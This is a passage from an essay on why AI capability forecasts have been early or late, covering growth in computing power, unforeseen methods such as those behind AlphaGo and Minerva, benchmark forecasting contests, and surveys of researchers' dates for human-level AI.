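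Moravec replied that AI research could never afford a serious supercomputer. A few laboratories had the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, but when he visited its makers in 1992, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of one. His desktop computer provided 20 at the time. He calculated that moving the equipment from 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have given those sites a hundredfold advantage, equivalent to about seven years of progress. But he thought a handful of people could not do all the necessary trial and error. His test of the Connection Machine came after the standstill had ended, so it is only indirect evidence about the best computers of the 1980s.

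Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware, such as vision, speech and chess, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need too much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to need more knowledge. Moravec answered that they had been mistaken about what intelligence requires. McCarthy, Moravec's former adviser, thought instead that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. The standstill was partly a choice, because some researchers did not think they needed faster machines.

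Chess is the best test of Moravec's explanation because chess programs were not held back by the standstill in computing power. Companies lent the programmers some of their fastest computers for the publicity, including machines being tested before delivery to nuclear weapons laboratories. Even so, a computer became champion thirty years later than Simon had predicted. A lack of compute growth may explain why road-following and speech recognition came late, but chess was late because Simon underestimated how much compute it needed.

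### How fast compute grows now

AI developers today get more than their share of the growth in computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For the leading language models, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly:

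| Measure | Yearly growth factor | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Training compute of notable models, since 2010 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Total capacity of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| New chip capacity sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

A forecaster's choice of measure can move the date by about three years. The first two rows cover the largest training runs, while the last two cover all AI chips, including those that run finished models. New chip capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

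Raw computing capacity doesn't measure improvements in how efficiently chips do useful work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a model can do with a given amount of compute, is harder to isolate. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. AI chips have historically provided only about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so even a ninefold fall leaves a factor of about seven for everything else. Some of that is better algorithms and smaller models, but lower profit margins may have contributed. The estimate also covers the cost of using a model rather than of training the first one to reach a given level. For both reasons,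 it would be a mistake to use it as the rate at which C* falls for a new capability.

### Who causes the growth

Premise 3, that compute grows whatever one team does, was nearly true for a chess programmer borrowing a computer built for a weapons laboratory. It is less true now, because most new capacity is being built for AI companies, which pay for much of it with their revenue and investors' money.

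Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. So even if OpenAI had stopped work, that would not have directly ended the growth in the world's AI compute. But OpenAI's share is rising, because its compute has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and kept growing at those rates, they would have about 80% within five years. Their compute could then grow hardly any faster than the world's, and the world's growth would depend mostly on them.

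Revenue from AI capabilities already pays for more computing power, so a capability that arrives early brings the next one sooner. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company signed contracts for several more gigawatts of computing in April. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

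Most of the growth in computing power comes from higher spending. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies are increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, while the computing power each dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. If a developer's training budget stopped growing, compute per training run would grow only at that 30% rate, and a thousandfold increase would take 26 years instead of five. The world's total computing power would grow faster for a while, since companies would keep adding new chips to the ones they already had.

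Spending cannot keep rising at this rate for long without a much larger economy. AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once the leading developers have taken over the compute that now goes to others, continued fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

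If growth in computing power slowed, the delay to a capability would depend heavily on how far growth fell. Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times today's compute, and compute grows fourfold a year for two years before growth slows. Compute has then risen 16-fold and must rise another 62.5-fold. If growth drops to 2.5-fold a year, the capability arrives after about 6.5 years instead of 5.0. If growth drops to 1.3-fold a year, the capability takes nearly 18 years. Having many competing teams would do little to prevent the delay, because the slowdown would affect every developer at about the same time.

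If a few capabilities come late, the feedback can also delay later ones, because investors may pay for fewer chips. Moravec describes something similar happening in the 1970s. AI's results looked unpromising, military research budgets fell after the Vietnam war, and the money available for each project's computer shrank about as fast as computers got cheaper. AI researchers therefore couldn't afford the growing computing power that was available to everyone else.

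## Methods that forecasters did not foresee

The arrival formula treats the compute that a capability needs as fixed, which assumes that nobody will change the method. This was nearly true for chess, because Deep Blue searched ahead much as earlier programs did, only far faster. In Go, and at first in mathematics, researchers succeeded with methods that the forecasts had left out.

Suppose the known methods in a field have the same chance of success every year and would take 12 years on average. After four years, someone invents a new method that would take another six years on average by itself. If work on the old methods continues, the average wait from the start falls to 6.3 years. Other numbers would change the size of the gain, but the new method could not delay the capability, which arrives as soon as either the old methods or the new one succeeds.

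This works only while the old methods stay open and funded. A fashionable method can draw people away from the others:

| What happens after four years | Average wait from the start |
|---|---|
| Nobody invents a new method | 12.0 years |
| A new method (six more years by itself) joins the old ones | 6.3 years |
| The same method replaces the old ones | 7.7 years |
| A worse method (24 more years by itself) replaces the old ones | 20.6 years |

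Switching entirely to a new method causes a delay only if the old method was better. Researchers usually switch because the new method is already producing better results, though a method that improves quickly at first may also stall sooner.

The argument also assumes that the forecaster counted only known methods. If the forecaster expects a breakthrough that doesn't come, the capability will arrive late. Sometimes no known method looks good enough, so any date is a guess about future inventions. For example, programs using standard AI methods had beaten the best people at most classical games, but in a survey of the field, Bouzy and Cazenave (2001) thought the board game Go would "require new AI problem solving methods".

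### Go before AlphaGo

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. A chess player has about 40 possible moves at each turn, and a Go player can have more than 250 (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, *Go-bot, Go*, 2014). Looking four turns ahead means checking about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Chess machines became about ten million times faster over forty years. The same gain would let a Go program that examined every move look only about three turns further ahead.

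Judging the positions at the end of the search was a bigger problem. A chess program can add up the value of the pieces and adjust for where they stand. Nobody could write down a good rule for Go, where a single stone is worth little and its value depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture it, which depends on all the other stones.

In 1997 Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1-dan, a strong amateur grade. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about that level, thought the answers were optimistic. He offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, according to computer-go.info. Cook accepted, and in 2010 Tromp beat a program called Many Faces of Go by four games to none, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. One match cannot show exactly when programs reached 1-dan, but it suggests that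 they did so later than the optimists of 1997 had expected.

Around 2005 programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out random games instead of judging positions. The program picks a position a few moves ahead and plays random legal moves for both sides until one wins. It adds the result to its statistics for that position and every position leading to it, adds another position to its tree of possibilities, and starts again. After many games, its statistics might show that random play wins 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another. The program spends most of its time on promising moves but still tries some it has hardly explored.

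In August 2009 a program of this kind, Fuego, beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on a small nine-by-nine board. Progress was slower on the full board. By 2014 the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional there, but only with a head start of four stones.

Schaeffer and Müller knew the field well, having helped to develop Fuego. In July 2014 they wrote that programs had improved dramatically when Monte Carlo methods arrived but more slowly in the few years before the article. They said that if researchers kept refining the method and added "a dash of knowledge", programs would "eventually" play as well as the best people, but they gave no date. They also described attempts to build programs that learn to play any game from its rules, and reported that machine learning had not yet had any real success in this work.

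### What learned networks added

Five months later, researchers reported that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, could choose good Go moves on its own. According to Chess Programming Wiki, the network beat the program GNU Go in 97% of games and matched a leading Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions per move.

AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Its policy network suggested moves worth considering, so the search had fewer branches to follow. Its value network estimated who was likely to win from a given position, a judgement that programmers had been unable to write down. Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) describes the training as combining supervised learning, which drew on human expertise, with reinforcement learning. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October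 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1.

Most accounts add that experts had expected such a win to take another ten years. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), which announced the first win, said this, and the Future of Life Institute reported much the same. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, David Fotland, who had written a Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented". These recollections all date from after the win. The forecast from July 2014, made before the win, said "eventually", a word people do not usually use for something they expect within two years. It is therefore consistent with the recollections, but it cannot show how many years early the win came.

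From 2008, all the leading Go programs used Monte Carlo techniques, according to computer-go.info. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, was still arguing for chess-style brute force in 2007, according to Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*, but no leading program took that route. Nobody can know whether brute force would have worked by 2016, or whether somebody would have tried deep networks sooner if Monte Carlo search had been less successful. The work on Monte Carlo search was still useful, because AlphaGo used it. New methods often improve old ones instead of competing with them, and in those cases keeping old routes open matters less.

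### The MATH benchmark

The evidence about mathematics is better, because forecasters gave numbers in advance. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. Its creators had found that larger models did only slightly better, and concluded that "we will need algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale" (quoted in Planned Obsolescence).

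The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score, from Google's model Minerva, was 50.3%.

Google published that score on the date the forecasts were for. If it had published a day later, the record on that date would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high instead of far too low. When a new method raises a score in one jump, progress can look faster or slower than forecast depending on the day it is measured.

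Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, attributed part of Minerva's gains to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked solutions so that the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Google built Minerva from PaLM, whose score on an easier set of school problems had risen by about 40 percentage points with this method. On other tasks, the gain had been 5 to 25 points.

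Google also trained Minerva further on mathematical and technical writing, including web pages with formulas that had often been filtered out of earlier training text. This extra text was about 5% the size of PaLM's original training data. PaLM scored 58.7% on MMLU's science and mathematics exam questions and Minerva scored 63.9%, so the specialised training perhaps added five points.

A third improvement needed no training. Minerva generated many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, which works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. This added almost 17 points on MATH, while making the model nearly nine times larger added 7.

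The benchmark's creators were right that scale alone would not be enough. The forecasters seem to have expected slow progress because new methods were needed, but the methods turned out to be simple and came within a year. A forecaster who knows that a capability needs an invention can infer little about when it will arrive without also knowing how hard the invention is.

Scores on the other benchmarks in the contest rose less. Those on MMLU and a video-recognition test still beat the forecasts, but the best score on a test of recognising images altered to fool the system was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%. Researchers had not found a comparable shortcut for that test.

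### Forecasting the same benchmarks again

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters did. In July 2022 he published forecasts for June 2023. His research group spent an hour listing possible improvements and estimating what each might add, which gave a score of about 71%. He also extrapolated from the past rate of progress, 2.9 points a month. Progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after a large early jump, so he assumed 60% of that rate, which also gave 71%. He then raised his forecast to 73% because the forecasters on Metaculus expected 74%.

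| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Past rate of progress with no slowdown | 85% | 89% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind's median in July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Actual best score | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's forecasts were close on both benchmarks, one slightly high and the other slightly low. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had and that Hypermind had done worst. These are only two results, but they suggest that people can learn to forecast a benchmark after one bad surprise.

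Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament at first gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, though Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed Minerva's result, in which case they were unaware of an existing method rather than unable to foresee a new one.

Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 set the new record on MATH. Steinhardt attributes about 11 points of the gain to a larger model with better and longer training, and about 8 to training it further on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had expected improvements in step-by-step reasoning, but mostly from better prompts. He had forgotten that new models would also learn from more data.

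Steinhardt also found a small case of researchers dropping an old method. The GPT-4 version had trained on 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva, and he estimates that this lowered its score by about a point. Old methods can also remain available without anyone combining them. In 2022, the two best models on the MMLU benchmark had different strengths, but one belonged to Google and the other to DeepMind, which were developing them separately. Combining their strengths would have raised the record by nearly seven points, but Steinhardt gave only a 65% chance that anyone would do it within a year.

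### A new method or a faster one

Much of the success in mathematics in 2025 and 2026 came from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, as OpenAI and Google did for the Olympiad. OpenAI released its first major model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. Forecasters in 2021 or 2022 could not have known how well this method would work, although later forecasters had evidence that it worked.

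Yet many later forecasts were just as wrong. The AI researchers who predicted that a famous open problem would be solved around 2054 did so in December 2024, three months after o1 appeared. In March 2025 Todd named four sources of progress: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and software that lets them act as agents. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But he underestimated the speed of progress, and several of his figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

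One of Todd's explanations is a version of the straight-line mistake that Shannon described. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. The doubling has to stop before 100%, but a forecaster who expects two more points each time can be badly wrong well before then.

Speed explains only part of the surprise, because Todd had also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas. This was a mistake about what the method could do, and it probably explains more of the surprise over open problems than speed does. Even someone who had predicted the FrontierMath scores exactly would have had to guess whether the same models could do original research.

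Even later, in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra similarly predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and Cotra concluded that her prediction had failed, though the verdict in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* is less clear-cut than it first seemed.

Forecasters who had just seen what the new method could do were sometimes very accurate. For example, Epoch AI found that the FrontierMath forecast by AI Digest's respondents was almost exactly right.

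Outsiders cannot always tell a new method from faster progress with an old one. Steinhardt warned in 2023 that companies might be using many unreported training tricks, and OpenAI kept some details of its Olympiad system secret. AI companies may have found several methods since 2024 that outsiders don't know about. Still, the public evidence suggests that forecasters did not foresee a method in Go and in the first MATH contest, and that by 2025 they were mostly underestimating a method they already knew about.

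### Allowing for methods nobody has thought of

A forecaster who lists possible improvements can add an "other" category for any the list misses. Steinhardt recommended this after his second forecast, because even a careful list had left out something as ordinary as more training data. It is difficult to decide how much to allow for that category.

Forecasters can use past rates to estimate the chance of another advance. Steinhardt counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set records on a broad range of tasks, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or about 18%. The same calculation works for new methods. A field that has produced three important ones in fifteen years has a rate of 0.2 a year, which gives a 63% chance of at least one more in the next five years. But three events are very few for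 estimating a rate, people disagree about which methods count as important, and the rate can't be used to predict how much the next one will help.

Forecasters can also correct for past errors, but this helps only if later errors are in the same direction. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, cited in a 2023 review on Open Philanthropy's website, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected too much progress. Anyone who corrected for this would have predicted later arrival dates for capabilities, just before language models began to beat nearly every forecast.

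The more serious danger is counting new methods twice. Suppose scores on a benchmark have risen by 10 points a year, 6 from compute and 4 from methods that nobody had foreseen. If both kinds of progress continue at these rates, a capability that needs 70 more points will arrive in seven years.

| What the forecaster counts | Points a year | Forecast wait | When the capability arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
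| Growth in compute only | 6 | 11.7 years | 4.7 years early |
| The whole past trend | 10 | 7 years | on time |
| The past trend plus 4 points for new methods | 14 | 5 years | 2 years late |

Forecasters should allow for unknown methods when they add up known sources of progress, but not when they extend a trend, because the trend already includes the effect of past inventions. It also includes the effect of past delays, so correcting it for the planning fallacy is the same kind of mistake, except that it makes the forecast too late instead of too early.

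A forecast that extends a trend can safely leave out an allowance for new methods only if the trend is long enough to include a typical number of inventions. In 2022, the trend on the MATH benchmark covered sixteen months, and almost all of the improvement came from one jump, Minerva. Extending that trend unchanged gave 85% for the next year, which was 15 points too high because it assumed another jump that large. In Go, a trend fitted to the years just after 2005 would have been too steep for the slower years that followed, and a trend fitted to those slower years would not have predicted AlphaGo's strength.

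Todd made the opposite mistake by not fully trusting the faster trend that began in 2024, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the new rate and the old one. The new rate already reflected the gains from reasoning models, and it continued. In early 2025, though, the faster trend was only about a year old, as short as the MATH trend that Steinhardt had been right to discount.

A forecaster can make a good allowance for new methods across the whole field without knowing which capability the next one will bring. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, the order in which they expected AI to reach milestones had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with what had happened by 2023, according to Asterisk. They expected the Angry Birds milestone to come first, but AI had still not reached it. A forecaster with a list of 32 milestones can reasonably expect a new method to bring a few of them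 early, but that is a weak reason to change the date for any particular one.

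## Whether the AI winters taught researchers to expect slow progress

Forecasters can notice that progress has sped up and still not fully trust it. In AI, the field's history may explain such doubts. It has been through two AI winters, periods of reduced funding and confidence that historians usually place in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s. The disappointments may have made researchers cautious about predicting anything dramatic. They may also have led people who had seen twenty years of small advances to expect the next twenty to be similar.

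Caution after the AI winters would affect what researchers were willing to say. If researchers also anchored on the slow progress of those decades, those who lived through them should forecast later dates than those who did not.

### Caution after 1973

After reading several histories of the field, Muehlhauser concluded that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because the early promises had failed. According to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history, which Muehlhauser quotes, older researchers gradually realised during the 1970s that their schedule had been far too optimistic. When AI revived in the early 1980s, some of them warned younger colleagues against overclaiming.

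But some of the pessimism came before the first winter. The 67 computer scientists whose forecasts Donald Michie published in 1973 had answered the survey in 1972, before the critical Lighthill report led the British government to cut its support for AI and before American military funding fell. Of these scientists, 42% thought machines with adult human intelligence were more than 50 years away, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 27% expected them within 20 years. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022.

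Researchers had setbacks to learn from before the AI winters. In 1966 an advisory committee found no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its translation projects. I. J. Good also revised his forecast before any winter had occurred. In 1962 he guessed that machines would transform science by 1978, but by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved sixteen years later in eight years.

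Historians disagree about whether funding was scarce in the mid-1970s. Nils Nilsson, in his history of AI, calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes". Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, remembered it as growing explosively. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder to him, because methods that worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. Researchers could have learned that technical lesson even without budget cuts.

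Caution about human-level AI did not stop people from being optimistic about other kinds. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to a narrow task. One configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

In 1984, at the height of that boom, a panel at the national AI conference in Austin discussed whether it would end badly. In the transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described a "deep unease" among researchers who had worked in AI for more than about four years. His worst case for the next five years was that the big American and Japanese programmes would fail, start-ups would collapse and everybody would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Some people were already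 calling this an "AI Winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, told the panel that ten years earlier a colleague had warned him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. He had not done it, and he now thought he might not manage it in fifty. He said he kept discovering new reasons why the problems were hard. Schank had been forecasting his own work, so this is a clear case of the planning fallacy.

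Schank also feared for the field's funding. Large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had little training in the subject, and he expected the companies' disappointed presidents to complain to senior defence officials. The panel is therefore evidence of two motives for caution: respect for the difficulty of the problems and fear of a backlash. Neither came from the second winter, which began after the panel.

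None of this shows that researchers privately expected human-level AI to come late. McCarthy said in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years, which is closer to declining to give a date than to forecasting a late one. Muehlhauser knows of no survey between 1972 and 2005, a period that includes both winters, that asked experts when it would arrive.

### Hanson's question to veterans

The best evidence about people who worked through the slow years comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. After returning to a conference on probability in AI in 2012, he estimated in *AI Progress Estimate* that the field had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed.

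Over the next five years, he asked other experts he met the same question about their own subfields. The table also shows how many years would remain if progress continued at a constant rate.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and others | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
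| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
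| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
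| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Peter Norvig's answer does not fit the table. He agreed with Cardie and Faltings and said speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years.

The calculation divides the years spent by the share of the distance covered, then subtracts the years spent. An answer of 5% for 20 years of work gives a total of 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, which leaves 380. Hanson concluded that, at the current rate of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces the same year, since 2012 + 380 = 2392.

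The answers are rough. Rossi thought constraint reasoning had come 10% of the way, while Faltings and Kautz thought constraint satisfaction, a nearly identical subject, had passed human level twenty years earlier. The experts also had to judge progress toward an endpoint nobody had seen. A small change in the answer moves the date a lot, since going from 5% to 10% brings it 200 years closer.

### Objections to the straight line

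A straight-line extrapolation assumes a constant pace. Of the nine experts whose views on pace AI Impacts could classify, four reported acceleration, three no change and two a slowdown. All four reports of acceleration came in 2014 or later, and three of the experts said it had begun only in the past few years. A twenty-year average would hide such a recent change.

Steady acceleration can look like very slow progress for a long time. Suppose ability doubles every five years, growing from 1 unit to 16 in twenty years. If human level is 301 units, the field has covered 15 of the 300 units it needed, or 5%. At the average pace so far, the rest would take another 380 years, but if the doubling continues, it will take only about 21.

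The extrapolation also depends on an assumption about compute. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about a thousandfold during the twenty years that the experts were judging. Another 380 years at that rate would multiply it by about 10⁵⁷, far more than any industry could deliver. A phrase like "current rates of progress" is therefore ambiguous. Anyone who expects results to continue at the old pace for centuries must either expect this impossible growth or believe that compute hardly matters. This is a strong objection to a date like 2392, but it doesn't by itself justify an earlier one, since progress might slow when compute stops growing.

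AI Impacts also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. But success in a few subfields might be enough, or some necessary subfields might not exist yet.

Hanson defended his approach in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, arguing that innovation consists mostly of small advances, so a sudden leap is unlikely. He said even AlphaGo was no bigger a jump than computer science had seen before. If he is right, the average pace is a better guide to future progress than any single breakthrough. But progress can still accelerate if the small advances come faster.

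Hanson called his calculation an outside view, the remedy psychologists recommend for the planning fallacy. The method is meant to correct forecasts of early completion, but in language, at least, it overcorrected, as it did for the observers in the computer study. Its dates were much too late. Cardie's answer implied human-level ability in about 2093 and Kautz's in about 2196, yet AI reached several of the researchers' language milestones by 2022. Nobody can judge the forecast for human-level AI as a whole until such AI arrives.

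Hanson's outside view was also unusual because there was no finished human-level AI to compare with. He had only one unfinished case and insiders' opinions about how much work remained. A forecaster must then decide whether to count progress in equal amounts or in doublings, and that choice affects the forecast far more than the decision to take an outside view.

### Anchoring, learning and fear for one's reputation

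Hanson's caution followed an early mistake of his own. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls reading about dramatic new AI demonstrations in 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student. He thought machines must be close to outdoing people at most kinds of thinking, so he left university for Silicon Valley and worked on AI for about nine years. He says he was "quite wrong" and that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. Writing after GPT-3's release, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI and offered to bet that it would not come within thirty years.

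If the AI winters did lead researchers to expect slow progress, that could be anchoring or sensible learning. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Unlike the number on the wheel, the past pace of AI is relevant, so starting from it is a mistake only if the forecaster then gives too little weight to newer evidence.

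A third possibility is that researchers gave late dates, or none, to protect their reputations. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Answers in a confidential survey | What happens when progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on slow decades | Later dates from veterans than from newcomers with the same information | Dates move too little, so further revisions go the same way |
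| Reasonable learning | Similar dates from people with the same information | Dates move as far as the evidence justifies, with errors in both directions |
| Fear for one's reputation | Earlier dates than the same people give in public | Private dates move before public ones |

Hanson argues that AI researchers learn from long experience. He told AI Impacts that veterans have seen many kinds of problem and can list the simplifications that made a success like AlphaGo possible, while newcomers are more tempted to think that a machine that matches people at one thing can soon match them at everything. That was a fair criticism of the founders' hopes for chess. It applies less well to methods that work on many problems at once, such as language models, because experience with earlier methods may mislead researchers about them.

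The worries about funding at the 1984 panel support the reputation explanation, but only for public statements. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that was confidential and whose invitation did not mention its content. Fear of embarrassment is unlikely to explain late dates in such a survey. A proper test would compare what the same people said in public and in private, but a confidential survey collects only their private answers.

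The later surveys contain something close to an anchoring experiment on AI dates. In 2023 Sandkühler and colleagues asked a random half of respondents for the probability of human-level AI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the year with a 50% chance was 34 years away for the first group and 17 for the second. The periods in the question may have acted as anchors, although people might answer the two forms differently for other reasons. Either way, because the groups were split at random, the gap came from the wording and not from memories of an AI winter.

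### Whether senior researchers gave later dates

The 2016 survey also included Hanson's question about the share of the distance covered. AI Impacts extended each answer in a straight line and sorted the results by how long the respondents had worked in their subfields:

| Time in subfield | Respondents | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
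| At least 20 years (also counted above) | 8 | 142 |
| All | 107 | 36 |

AI Impacts calculated these dates; the respondents did not give them. If progress has accelerated, the calculation gives veterans later dates even when everyone agrees about the facts, so the later dates may not show that veterans expected slower progress.

Suppose a field must cover 100 units of progress. It covers half a unit a year for fifteen years, then 2 units a year for five. A researcher who has been there all twenty years correctly reports that the field has covered 17.5% of the distance, which implies another 94 years at the average pace. One who joined five years ago correctly reports that it has since covered 10 of the 92.5 units that remained, which implies another 41. Neither is biased, and both would forecast 41 years if they used the recent pace.

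Newcomers may also choose fields that are moving fast. Hanson tried to avoid this by asking about each subfield as people saw it twenty years earlier. The 2016 survey let respondents name their own areas, and many named "deep learning" or machine learning as a whole. Answers from people in those broad areas implied a wait of 32 years, compared with 44 for people in narrower ones.

When researchers gave dates directly, the effect of experience mostly disappeared. Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a respondent's date for human-level AI. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in seniority lengthened the forecast wait by about 10%, but the 95% range ran from about 15% shorter to 42% longer, so the data do not rule out a moderate effect. For comparison, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates forecast a wait of 30 years,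 while those who had studied in North America forecast 74. Sandkühler and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of time in the field or citations in 2023.

These surveys are a poor test of the winters' effect on expectations, however, because few respondents had lived through one. The median respondent had a six-year career in the 2016 survey and had spent five years in their area in the 2023 survey. Only eight people in AI Impacts' 2016 calculation had spent twenty years in their subfield. The surveys also miss researchers who gave up on AI during a winter, and they may have been the most pessimistic.

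An older survey reported eminent researchers' answers separately. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the median date for a 50% chance as 2050 among the 29 who replied out of the field's hundred most cited authors, and 2040 among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence (machines with general abilities). The difference may come from who attends such conferences rather than from seniority, since attendees probably already think the goal is within reach.

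In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh made this point about the conferences and predicted that mainstream researchers would be more cautious. In his survey, the median date was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. The public gave 2039, more than twenty years earlier, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The experts' greater caution could come from the memory of past failures or from a better understanding of what remained to be done.

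### How quickly the survey dates moved

If the winters had made researchers cautious, the effect should have faded as newcomers joined a field that was doing well. For several years, the dates moved the other way:

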